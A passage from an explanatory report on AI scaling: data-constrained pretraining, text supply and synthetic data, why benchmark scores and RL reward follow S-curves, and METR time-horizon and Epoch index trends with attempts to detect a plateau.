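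An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as a single model, but Kim and colleagues avoided most of that extra compute by training one small model to imitate the ensemble. The small model kept 83% of the benefit. Their best recipe, which increased both the number of models and their size, needed about a fifth as much text as the standard recipe to reach the same loss.

A year later, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, asked how to divide a given amount of compute among model size, epochs and ensemble members. They used 100 million tokens and models of up to 398 million parameters. With Lovelace and colleagues' recipe, the loss reached a minimum of 3.35 at about 10¹⁹ FLOP and then rose, partly because the recipe used the same weight decay for every run. Baron and colleagues searched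 for the best settings in 110 combinations of text, model size and epochs. They found that a model with ten times the parameters needed about 2.5 times the weight decay, and that training for ten times the epochs needed about 4.6 times as much. Using these rules and ensembles, they reached a loss of 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and below 3.20 at 10²⁰.

When text is scarce, compute therefore keeps helping for longer than earlier results suggested. It is uncertain how far this applies to commercial models, since Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 180,000 times as many tokens as Kim and colleagues used. Lyu presents a theoretical result that larger datasets can usefully be repeated more times, but it covers linear regression, a much simpler case. If language models behave the same way, small experiments overstate how severe the shortage would be at full scale.

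### How much text is left

The standard estimate of the supply, published in 2024 by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, puts the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use, with a plausible range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They expected training datasets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032. Baron and colleagues cite only 2026. Kim and colleagues draw on the same research to report that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3%, while the compute for pretraining quadruples.

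The forecast has held up reasonably well so far. Qwen3, released in 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the estimated stock. If compute quadruples every year and developers divide it evenly between parameters and text, a dataset of that size would double every year and reach 300 trillion tokens in about 2028. A developer who started with more text than Alibaba would reach that limit sooner. At that rate of growth, the fivefold saving that Kim and colleagues achieved would postpone the shortage by about two and a half years.

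According to the loss formula, however, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a very long time. The floor on loss would be only 0.012 above E. Training once on all that text at Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter would take a model with 15 trillion parameters and nearly 6,000 times Qwen3's training compute. Text is running short much earlier because developers train small models on far more text per parameter than that. They could respond to a shortage by making models larger, but larger models cost more to run.

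The stock of text may also become harder to use. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, a commentary on Stanford's yearly AI Index, repeats an estimate that AI systems may now produce more than half of new online content, and says that data owners are restricting access. A count of all the text on the web would then overstate how much human writing developers can obtain.

### Synthetic text, paid experts and RL

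The cheapest substitute for human text is synthetic text, which a language model generates, often by rewording what people have already written. While developing Kimi K2, Moonshot AI trained one early version on the same encyclopedia text ten times, and another on ten rewordings of it, once each. The second version answered 29% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 24% for the first. The rewordings added no facts, so the gain came from making better use of the facts already in the text.

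Synthetic text is still not replacing real data in pretraining, according to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026*. One danger of training on it is model collapse, in which models get worse as each generation trains on the output of the last. Rare patterns disappear first. Suppose a pattern occurs in one document in a million, and a model generates a million documents to train its successor. Even if the model reproduces the pattern at exactly the right rate, there is a 37% chance that none of those documents contains it, in which case neither the successor nor any later model in the chain can learn it. The pattern survives if developers keep the original human text in every training set, so the risk is greatest when they replace that text or can no longer tell it apart from synthetic text.

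Developers can also discard bad synthetic code and mathematics, using the same kinds of checker as in RL. An essay about history is much harder to check this way, so synthetic text is likely to be more useful for code and mathematics than for subjects like history.

Developers also pay specialists to solve difficult problems and write out their reasoning. This supplies material that is scarce on the web, but it cannot match the web's volume. If a specialist wrote 1,000 tokens an hour and charged $50 an hour (both figures are invented for illustration), a billion tokens would cost $50 million. A trillion tokens, which is less than 3% of Qwen3's training text, would cost $50 billion.

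For RL, developers need environments instead of human examples. An RL environment supplies a problem, tools and a checker. For example, the problem might be a faulty program, and the checker a set of tests that the repaired version must pass. People or other models have to build these environments, so the shortage shifts from text to environments. RL does not change the floor in the loss formula, because it trains the model to succeed at tasks rather than to predict text.

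### The AI100 panel and the choice of text

In November 2026, a 12-member expert panel concluded that these constraints were already affecting the field. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) appoints such a panel every five years, and the latest included Sara Hooker, whose objections to scaling appear in the previous section. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but finds that new, high-quality data is now in short supply and that compute for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel expects progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

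Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the report's 12 main conclusions. The first is that scaling is running into limits of data and compute, which shifts the frontier towards reasoning and the compute that models use while answering. The last is that, if the current pace continues, the next five years should bring as many surprises as the previous five. The panel therefore describes a change in where gains come from and does not forecast that capability will level off. The panel's complaint about cost is a judgement about value for money, since Stanford HAI finds that training compute has continued to rise.

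A shortage of new text matters less if developers can choose better from the text they have. Models learn rare patterns last, and advanced mathematics is much rarer on the web than gossip or advertising. A model trained on a general sample of web text therefore needs enormous scale to learn much of it. Raising the share of mathematics in the training text lets a smaller model learn it with less compute. The floor in the worked example doesn't rule this out, because it applies to average error on one fixed mixture of text. A model can get much better at mathematics while getting slightly worse at predicting gossip.

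However carefully developers select text, the best material on a subject runs out long before the web does. They then have to repeat it, and methods for scarce data are already useful for this. Kim and colleagues continued training a pretrained model on mathematical web text. An ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens outperformed a model trained in the standard way on the full 73 billion. They trained the standard model with its designers' published settings, so some of the ensemble's advantage may come from better tuning.

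## Why test scores and reinforcement learning trace S-curves

As training compute grows, test scores often improve slowly at first, unlike the same models' loss. Scores can only range from zero to 100%, so the curve must flatten at both ends, but its shape in between depends on how prediction errors turn into right and wrong answers.

### From loss to a right answer

A loss of ℓ on one token corresponds to a probability of e^(−ℓ). If a correct answer is k tokens long and the model's average loss on those tokens is ℓ, the model generates the whole answer with probability

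p = e^(−kℓ)

As an invented example, suppose that the answer has ten tokens and that the loss on them halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Training compute | Loss per token | Probability of the right answer | Rise from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.03% | |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.8% | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 0.2 | 13.5% | 11.7 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 36.8% | 23.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 60.7% | 23.9 points |
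| 100,000 | 0.025 | 77.9% | 17.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0125 | 88.2% | 10.4 points |

The loss falls by less in every row, but the probability rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. It rises fastest when kℓ = 1, where the model gets the answer right 37% of the time. This shape is a Gompertz curve, which resembles the logistic curve but is asymmetric. Longer answers reach the steep part later. In the row where the model has a 78% chance of getting a ten-token answer right, it would have only an 8% chance with a 100-token answer. The chances are better on real questions, because several wordings may count as correct.

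The irreducible loss of ordinary text doesn't cap this probability, because a sum has only one right answer and the loss on that answer can approach zero.

### From one question to a whole test

Multiple-choice tests raise the bottom of the curve, because a model that can't solve any of the questions still gets some right by chance. With four options, picking at random scores 25% on average. A model that can solve 60% of the questions and picks at random on the rest averages 70%.

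Averaging over many questions also produces an S-curve. If a model always gives its most probable answer, it gets each question either right or wrong, and each question flips from wrong to right as compute grows. The score is the percentage that have flipped. If 100 questions flip in groups of 5, 20, 50, 20 and 5 over five tenfold increases in compute, the score goes from 5% to 25%, 75%, 95% and 100%, rising fastest in the middle because most of the questions are moderately difficult.

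The same models would trace a different curve on a different set of questions. If half the questions were easy and half were extremely hard, the score would rise to 50%, stay there for a long time, and then rise again, even if the models improved steadily. Mistakes in the answer key lower the top of the curve. If 5 of the 100 answers in the key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 95%.

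Test scores are also harder to predict than loss, because loss averages over every token in a large body of text, while a test score depends on only a few tokens. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) review earlier work in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* and note that scores often follow simple formulas when researchers train a controlled series of models. The pattern is weaker across models from different developers, who use different data, model designs and post-training.

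### What the best models score at each level of compute

To account for this variation, Zhang and colleagues looked at the scores of the best models at each level of pretraining compute, rather than the average score. They used about 5,000 existing results, largely from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that closed in March 2025. They tested about 2,400 more models, including releases up to March 2026. Many entries are variants of the same base model that different people had trained further, but the horizontal axis shows only the base model's pretraining compute.

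For each of six tests, they estimated a boundary that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should fall below. They avoided using the single best score because some are suspicious. One variant of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on difficult mathematics, while the next-best variant of the same model scored 8%. The formula for the boundary is a logistic curve in z, the base-10 logarithm of compute:

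score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here y₀ is the bottom of the curve, y₀ + L is its ceiling, and a and β set its position and steepness. The fitting method penalises a score above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve towards the top of the data.

| Test | What it covers | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Change between periods |
|---|---|---|---|
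| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 83% | Some, early on |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Little |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56% | Little |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a set of contest mathematics | 54% | Clear rise |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Little |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Little |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundaries lasted by dividing the leaderboard into four periods, fitting a curve to each of the first three, and checking each curve against models from the following period. If a boundary still held, 98% of the newer models would lie below it. For these curves, the actual share differed from 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average. The average difference was 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute, 2.8 for a staircase with one level for each band of compute, and 2.4 for a more flexible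 rising curve.

Compute therefore helps to predict the best scores, but the evidence for an S shape in particular is thin, since the staircase predicted them almost as well. Zhang and colleagues also compared periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped. Their test shows that most boundaries were stable for a few months at a time, but not that the curves would correctly predict the scores of larger models, so the curves' ceilings remain largely untested.

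Mathematics was the main exception. Its boundary kept rising, and among the newer models it rose mainly at high compute. In a separate fit, the estimated score of the best 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest dates in the data, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The large gain on MATH Level 5 is consistent with a boundary that moved mainly at high compute, because small models can now use a lot of training compute. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens, as many as Qwen3, would use 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

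Post-training probably explains much of the rise. Base models score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. The horizontal axis doesn't include RL compute, so adding RL moves a model straight up the graph.

Leaked test questions could also raise scores. Zhang and colleagues checked 90 leading models for this by comparing their scores on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, with their scores on an older set of problems. If both scores follow S-curves in compute, their log odds should lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against each other. Models released after the contest scored slightly higher on it than expected from the line, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

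### A predicted ceiling of 95%

In the personal essay *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) makes a much stronger claim from much less data. Shukla fits an S-curve to MMLU-Pro scores and predicts that they will level off near 95%. Shukla treats a score of 90% as a stand-in for human-like general intelligence and concludes that scale alone will not produce such intelligence.

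Shukla bases the curve on two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10²⁵, and takes an exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues. An S-curve has a ceiling, a midpoint and a steepness, and two points cannot determine all three, so the ceiling depends mostly on the assumptions.

Those assumptions have problems. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula, six times the figure in the essay. The two anchors would then be a factor of 1.6 apart instead of ten. The other anchor is a guess, because Anthropic has not published the training compute of Claude 4.1. The exponent of 0.34 describes how loss falls with the number of parameters. For compute, Hoffmann and colleagues' constants give an exponent of about 0.15, well outside the essay's uncertainty range of 0.26 to 0.42.

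The essay's own numbers also suggest a higher ceiling. Shukla's curve passes 90% at 10²⁵ FLOP and reaches 95% at 5.6 × 10²⁵, but a logistic curve never reaches its ceiling, so its ceiling must be above 95%. At 90%, the score is rising at a rate of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, and each further tenfold increase divides that rate by 3.6. The remaining gains add up to 12 / ln 3.6, or about 9 points, which would put the ceiling near 99%.

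Shukla tried several other formulas, including the Gompertz curve, and found that they agreed at high compute. But the formulas named in the essay all level off by design, so their agreement isn't evidence that the language models will level off.

The gains shrink partly because scores are approaching 100%. The slowdown looks much milder when measured in errors instead of right answers, because going from 90% to 95% halves the errors. On Shukla's curve, that halving takes 5.6 times the compute, while halving the reducible loss in pretraining takes about 50 times the compute.

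A ceiling on MMLU-Pro would not be a ceiling on capability either, because two models that both score 95% on it could differ greatly on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues describe MMLU-Pro as one of several tests that researchers wrote to leave room for improvement after models had saturated older ones. They also found that larger models still have a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro, which suggests that scale was still helping even on this test.

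### Why RL starts and finishes slowly

RL reward usually has the same upper limit as a test score, and the way RL works gives a second reason for an S-curve.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model generates a group of answers to each problem, often 16, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time produces a group with both right and wrong answers only 15% of the time. At a success rate of 50% almost every group is mixed, and at 99% the share of mixed groups is back to 15%. Learning on any one problem should therefore be slow at first, fast in the middle and slow at the end.

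The most thorough measurements come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one chip.) In most of them, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They kept back 1,000 of the problems and, every 100 training steps, measured how often the model solved those. They describe the result with the formula

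R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of correct answers after RL compute C, and R₀ is the share before RL. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. This is the ordinary logistic curve with the logarithm of compute in place of time.

With B = 1, the fraction at C = C_mid is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. At ten times C_mid it is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%, and at a hundred times it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 99%. The table also includes a steeper curve with B = 1.92, the value for one of the study's main runs.

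| RL compute | Share of the total gain, B = 1 | Share of the total gain, B = 1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of C_mid | 9% | 1% |
| C_mid | 50% | 50% |
| 10 × C_mid | 91% | 98.8% |
| 100 × C_mid | 99% | 99.99% |

Well above C_mid, the curve is a power law. The part of the gain still missing is close to (C_mid/C)^B, so with B = 1 it is about one tenth at ten times C_mid and one hundredth at a hundred times. The formula then becomes

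R ≈ A − D/C^B, where D = (A − R₀) × C_mid^B

This is the pretraining law E + K/C^κ turned upside down, with A in place of the irreducible loss, but RL approaches its limit much faster. Ten times the compute removes a third of the reducible loss in pretraining, while in RL, with B = 1.92, it achieves almost 99% of the remaining gain. An RL run on a fixed set of problems can therefore achieve nearly all its possible improvement within a range of compute that would barely change the pretraining loss.

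The evidence for a slow start is weaker than the evidence for a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues report that reward rises quickly and almost linearly for roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and they exclude that period from most fits. Progress on individual problems may start slowly, but a model that has already learned to reason from worked examples solves many problems some of the time, so its average reward can rise immediately.

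### Predicting a 100,000 GPU-hour run

In their largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and continued the run to 100,000. The fit put the ceiling at 64.5% of the problems, and the later measurements followed the predicted curve closely. They also fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run with a larger mixture-of-experts model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and the run followed that curve when they continued it to 45,000.

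A power law fitted to the same stretch of the 8-billion-parameter run did much worse, predicting a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves everything. When the fit left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours, the predicted ceiling fell to 0.74, while the S-curve still gave 0.645. The power law gave the right ceiling only when it was fitted to late data alone, such as the stretch from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. This is expected algebraically, since the two formulas agree only near the top.

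This is good evidence that RL reward levels off, and better evidence than anyone has for test scores. But the forecast was easier than the doubling of compute suggests. According to the fitted constants, the model had already made 93% of its gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and reached 98% by 100,000, so the experiment confirmed the ceiling of a curve that was already flattening. Predicting the ceiling from the early, steep part would be much harder.

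### Which choices raise the ceiling

Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model approach it sooner. The table shows the standard version of ScaleRL, the study's recipe, and three changes to it. The last column is calculated from the fitted constants.

| Run | Ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | GPU-hours for 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 | 8,000 |
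| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 36,000 |
| Larger batches, 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 40,000 |
| Larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 16,000 |

When Khatri and colleagues repeated the standard run three times, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 0.015 either way, so they treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise. All three changes in the table exceed that margin. Longer answers and larger batches also slowed learning, so a developer who compared methods in short runs would have chosen shorter answers and smaller batches, which have lower ceilings. The larger model matched the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute and then surpassed it.

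In early comparisons with a simpler recipe, using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Numerical precision matters because the program that generates answers and the program that updates the model give slightly different probabilities to the same token, and RL is sensitive to the mismatch. Replacing DAPO, a popular rule for turning rewards into parameter changes, with a newer rule called CISPO also raised the ceiling by a large margin.

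Other choices mostly affected speed. They included how to average over answers of different lengths, how to rescale rewards, and how to coordinate the chips that generate answers with those that update the model. In the coordination method that worked best, the generating chips switch to each new version of the model as soon as it is ready, even partway through an answer, so fewer chips sit idle.

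However, whether a choice affects the ceiling or the speed depends on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices, then undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings stayed within the 0.02 margin. The precision fix, which had raised the ceiling by 0.09 in the simpler recipe, made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped Llama 4 Scout. Going back to DAPO left the ceiling about the same but lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. A low ceiling may therefore come from a fault that engineers can fix in more than one way, and need not be a limit of RL itself.

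A higher score on the held-out problems also doesn't guarantee a more capable model, because those problems came from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving while the held-out score was still rising.

### An S-curve or a straight line

A year later, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a simpler formula, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points:

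R = R₀ + b × ln(C/C_ref)

Here b is the slope and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. With compute on a logarithmic axis, this formula gives a straight line, and the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight too. With B = 1, a model has made 33% of its gain at half of C_mid, 50% at C_mid and 67% at twice C_mid, or about 17 points per doubling. The next two doublings add only 13 and 9 points, so measurements that end near twice C_mid would fit either formula.

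Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on those problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps, and the fits were almost indistinguishable. On the 2024 AIME, for example, each formula explained about 98% of the variation in the scores of both runs.

They then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run levelled off. The S-curve predicted its later scores better on three of the tests, including AIME, and on the average, while the straight line increasingly overestimated them. Both formulas were less reliable at predicting scores on coding and planning tests. Neither formula was better overall, and with one run of each kind, chance may explain part of the difference.

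The straight line must eventually fail because scores cannot exceed 100%. For the mixed run on the 2024 AIME, it would reach that limit at about 280 times the compute used by step 200. But an S-curve fitted too early can give a nearly meaningless ceiling. For the mathematics run on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the best fit had a ceiling of 100%, the highest value the method allowed, and a midpoint of more than a million GPU-hours.

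The fitted ceiling also depended on the unit used to measure compute. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, it was 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when measured in training steps. Both fits used the same scores, but the points were spaced differently because answers grew longer during training, so later steps took more GPU-hours.

Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why both formulas fit. In their simplified model of RL, training mainly changes how often a language model chooses each of the reasoning strategies it already has. They prove that both formulas closely approximate the resulting improvement over a limited range of compute. A good fit in the middle of a run is therefore poor evidence that performance will eventually plateau or that it will grow forever.

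### What a ceiling in RL applies to

Khatri and colleagues state that their formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data. The fixed set of problems helps explain why their runs level off. As the model improves, it solves more of the problems on every attempt and learns nothing further from those. Their recipe permanently drops a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time, so the supply of useful problems shrinks.

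The runs by Cheng and colleagues show how much the choice of training problems can affect the ceiling. With mathematics problems alone, the fitted ceiling on the 2024 AIME was 36%. Adding coding problems, which made up less than a tenth of the new set, raised it to 47%, even though AIME contains no programming.

Both predicted RL ceilings were also far below what the 14-billion-parameter starting model could do with enough attempts. Before any RL, it solved 90% of the same AIME problems at least once in 1,024 tries. When Cheng and colleagues instead trained it to imitate 40,000 worked solutions from a larger model, it averaged 63% in single attempts, well above both ceilings. That training damaged other skills, though, and its LiveCodeBench score fell from 29% to 19%.

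## Whether a plateau can be seen before it arrives

Each RL ceiling in the experiments above applied to one model, one method and one set of problems. Year-to-year progress mixes many models and methods, and nobody can rerun it under controlled conditions, so forecasters have only a single, still-rising curve to work from.

### Why early data do not fix the ceiling

In the logistic formula y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), the 1 in the denominator hardly matters while the curve is far below its ceiling K. The formula then reduces to

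y ≈ a × e^(rt), where a = K × e^(−r·t₀)

Early measurements determine the growth rate r and the starting value a. They cannot determine the ceiling K and the midpoint t₀ separately, because a higher ceiling with a later midpoint can give the same a. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

For example, two curves can both start at about 1 and at first double in every unit of time, even though one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000.

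| Time, in doublings | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 13.8 | 15.7 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 72 | 204 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 5.6 |

The two curves differ by less than 5% while the lower one is below 5. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the midpoint by only 3.3 doublings, which would be about 13 months if capability doubled every four months.

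The first sign of a ceiling is a longer doubling time. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is r × (1 − y/K), where r is the initial rate, y is the current level and K is the ceiling. This rate is only 5% below its initial value when y reaches 5% of the ceiling, and it has halved by the midpoint. To detect the ceiling early, a forecaster has to measure growth precisely enough to notice a small change in its rate.

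### How METR measures capability

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, publishes the best-known measurements of AI capability over time. It gives the same software tasks to programmers and to AI models. The length of a task is the average time taken by the programmers who completed it, usually out of about four attempts. METR then estimates how each model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula as

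ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task of length t, α is the model's ability, and β sets how fast the chance falls with length. The chance is 50% when log₂(t) equals α/β, so the model's 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β).

If ability rises by the same amount every year, the time horizon grows exponentially, but the success rate on any one task follows an S-curve. With β = 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes an eight-hour task 5% of the time. With each doubling of the horizon, up to 64 hours, the success rate rises to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Scores on a test can therefore level off while the horizon keeps doubling and ability keeps improving at the same rate.

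*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for the models that marked the main advances. The last column is calculated from these estimates.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
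| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The latest doubling time would be about seven months at the bottom of that range and about six weeks at the top. Lee concludes that the acceleration the table seems to show may be a statistical artefact.

An apparent slowdown could be just as misleading. The top of the interval is 5.5 times the estimate, and the two curves in the worked example do not differ by that factor until the lower one has reached 91% of its ceiling. Pooling many models gives a more precise trend, but the newest models, where a slowdown would first appear, have the widest intervals.

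### A test that runs out of hard tasks

The interval is wide because METR can only locate a model's horizon between tasks the model completes and tasks it fails. According to METR (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite has few very long tasks, and that their lengths are more often guessed than measured. She describes the suite as nearly saturated. METR designed its measure to have no built-in maximum, but any fixed set of tasks limits how long a horizon it can measure.

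Adding harder tasks changes the measured trend as well as the range of the test. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. If capability followed a logistic curve, its doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to 165 only once it had reached about a fifth of its ceiling. Changing the tasks therefore shifted the estimated doubling time by as much as a real approach to a ceiling might.

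The growth rate is still much better known than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number does not change the doubling time, but one that grows with task length would, for instance if METR had recruited stronger programmers for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

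Nguyen and Fithian tested whether every doubling of METR's time horizon takes the same gain in ability. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better on all 12 of their measures. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. Most of the increase in horizon from GPT-4 to o1 falls within the 2-to-30-minute range.

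Their result matters for any future plateau because the relation between length and difficulty may change again for tasks longer than 30 hours, the longest in METR's suite. If difficulty rose steeply there, horizons would grow more slowly even if models kept improving at the same rate, and the chart would show a plateau. If difficulty rose only slightly, horizons would grow faster without any faster improvement in the models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially so far.

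METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* emphasises that a program scores every task, that none involves other agents, and that few penalise mistakes. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

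### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score, so it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. Like METR's method, it estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together, but its points have no everyday meaning. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's own version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT.

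Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among models with both measurements, about five points on Epoch's index have corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success. Fourteen points a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, which matches METR's 131 days. This agreement is not independent evidence, because the conversion comes from the same models, but it shows how much the shape of progress depends on the scale. The same improvement is a straight line on Epoch's index, an exponential in METR's hours and an S-curve on any one test, so a claim that capability follows an S-curve means little without a stated unit.

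The index has sped up once, in 2024, and Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability that year. At about the same time, developers released the first reasoning models, which they had trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch cautions that these measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and RL works best. The speed-up may have been smaller in other fields.

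On a logistic S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls from the start, so the doubling time can only get longer. If the doubling time really shortened in 2024, one such curve cannot describe the whole history, although a new one may have begun.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

METR considered an S-curve in its original study and reported that the best fit put the inflection point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025. They argued that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth, but did not claim to have shown that progress was ending.

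The two fits differ partly because they measure errors differently. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. A 10% miss on GPT-5's horizon, 137 minutes on METR's original scale, is 14 minutes, more than three times GPT-4's whole horizon. Their curve therefore depends almost entirely on the few latest models, which span too short a period to show exponential growth clearly.

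A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best models of April and July 2025 had time horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes, so an inflection around then would put the ceiling between three and four hours. On METR's revised scale, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, the ceiling would be five or six hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the paper, has an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Only the bottom of its confidence interval is compatible with the predicted ceiling.

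Ge and colleagues preferred a second model, in which progress has two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base part stands for pretraining and ordinary post-training, and the reasoning part for training models to reason. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. In the fit, the base part's inflection point fell in November 2024 and the reasoning part's in June 2026. The fitted model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off.

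Ge and colleagues report that the two-part S-curve fitted better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 204 compared with 340. But a two-part version built from exponentials had an error of 2,875. It should have fitted at least as well as METR's curve, because it can reproduce that curve almost exactly if γ₂ is close to zero. The difference must come from the fitting method, which optimised predictions of success on individual tasks instead of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that their model has more parameters.

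Results since July 2026 count against their forecast, though not decisively. METR still found exponential growth on some tasks in November, when the forecast curve should have begun to flatten. But growth in hours is fastest at the inflection point, so strong gains a few months later are compatible with an S-curve that has a higher ceiling or a later midpoint.

### How a chain of S-curves hides its end

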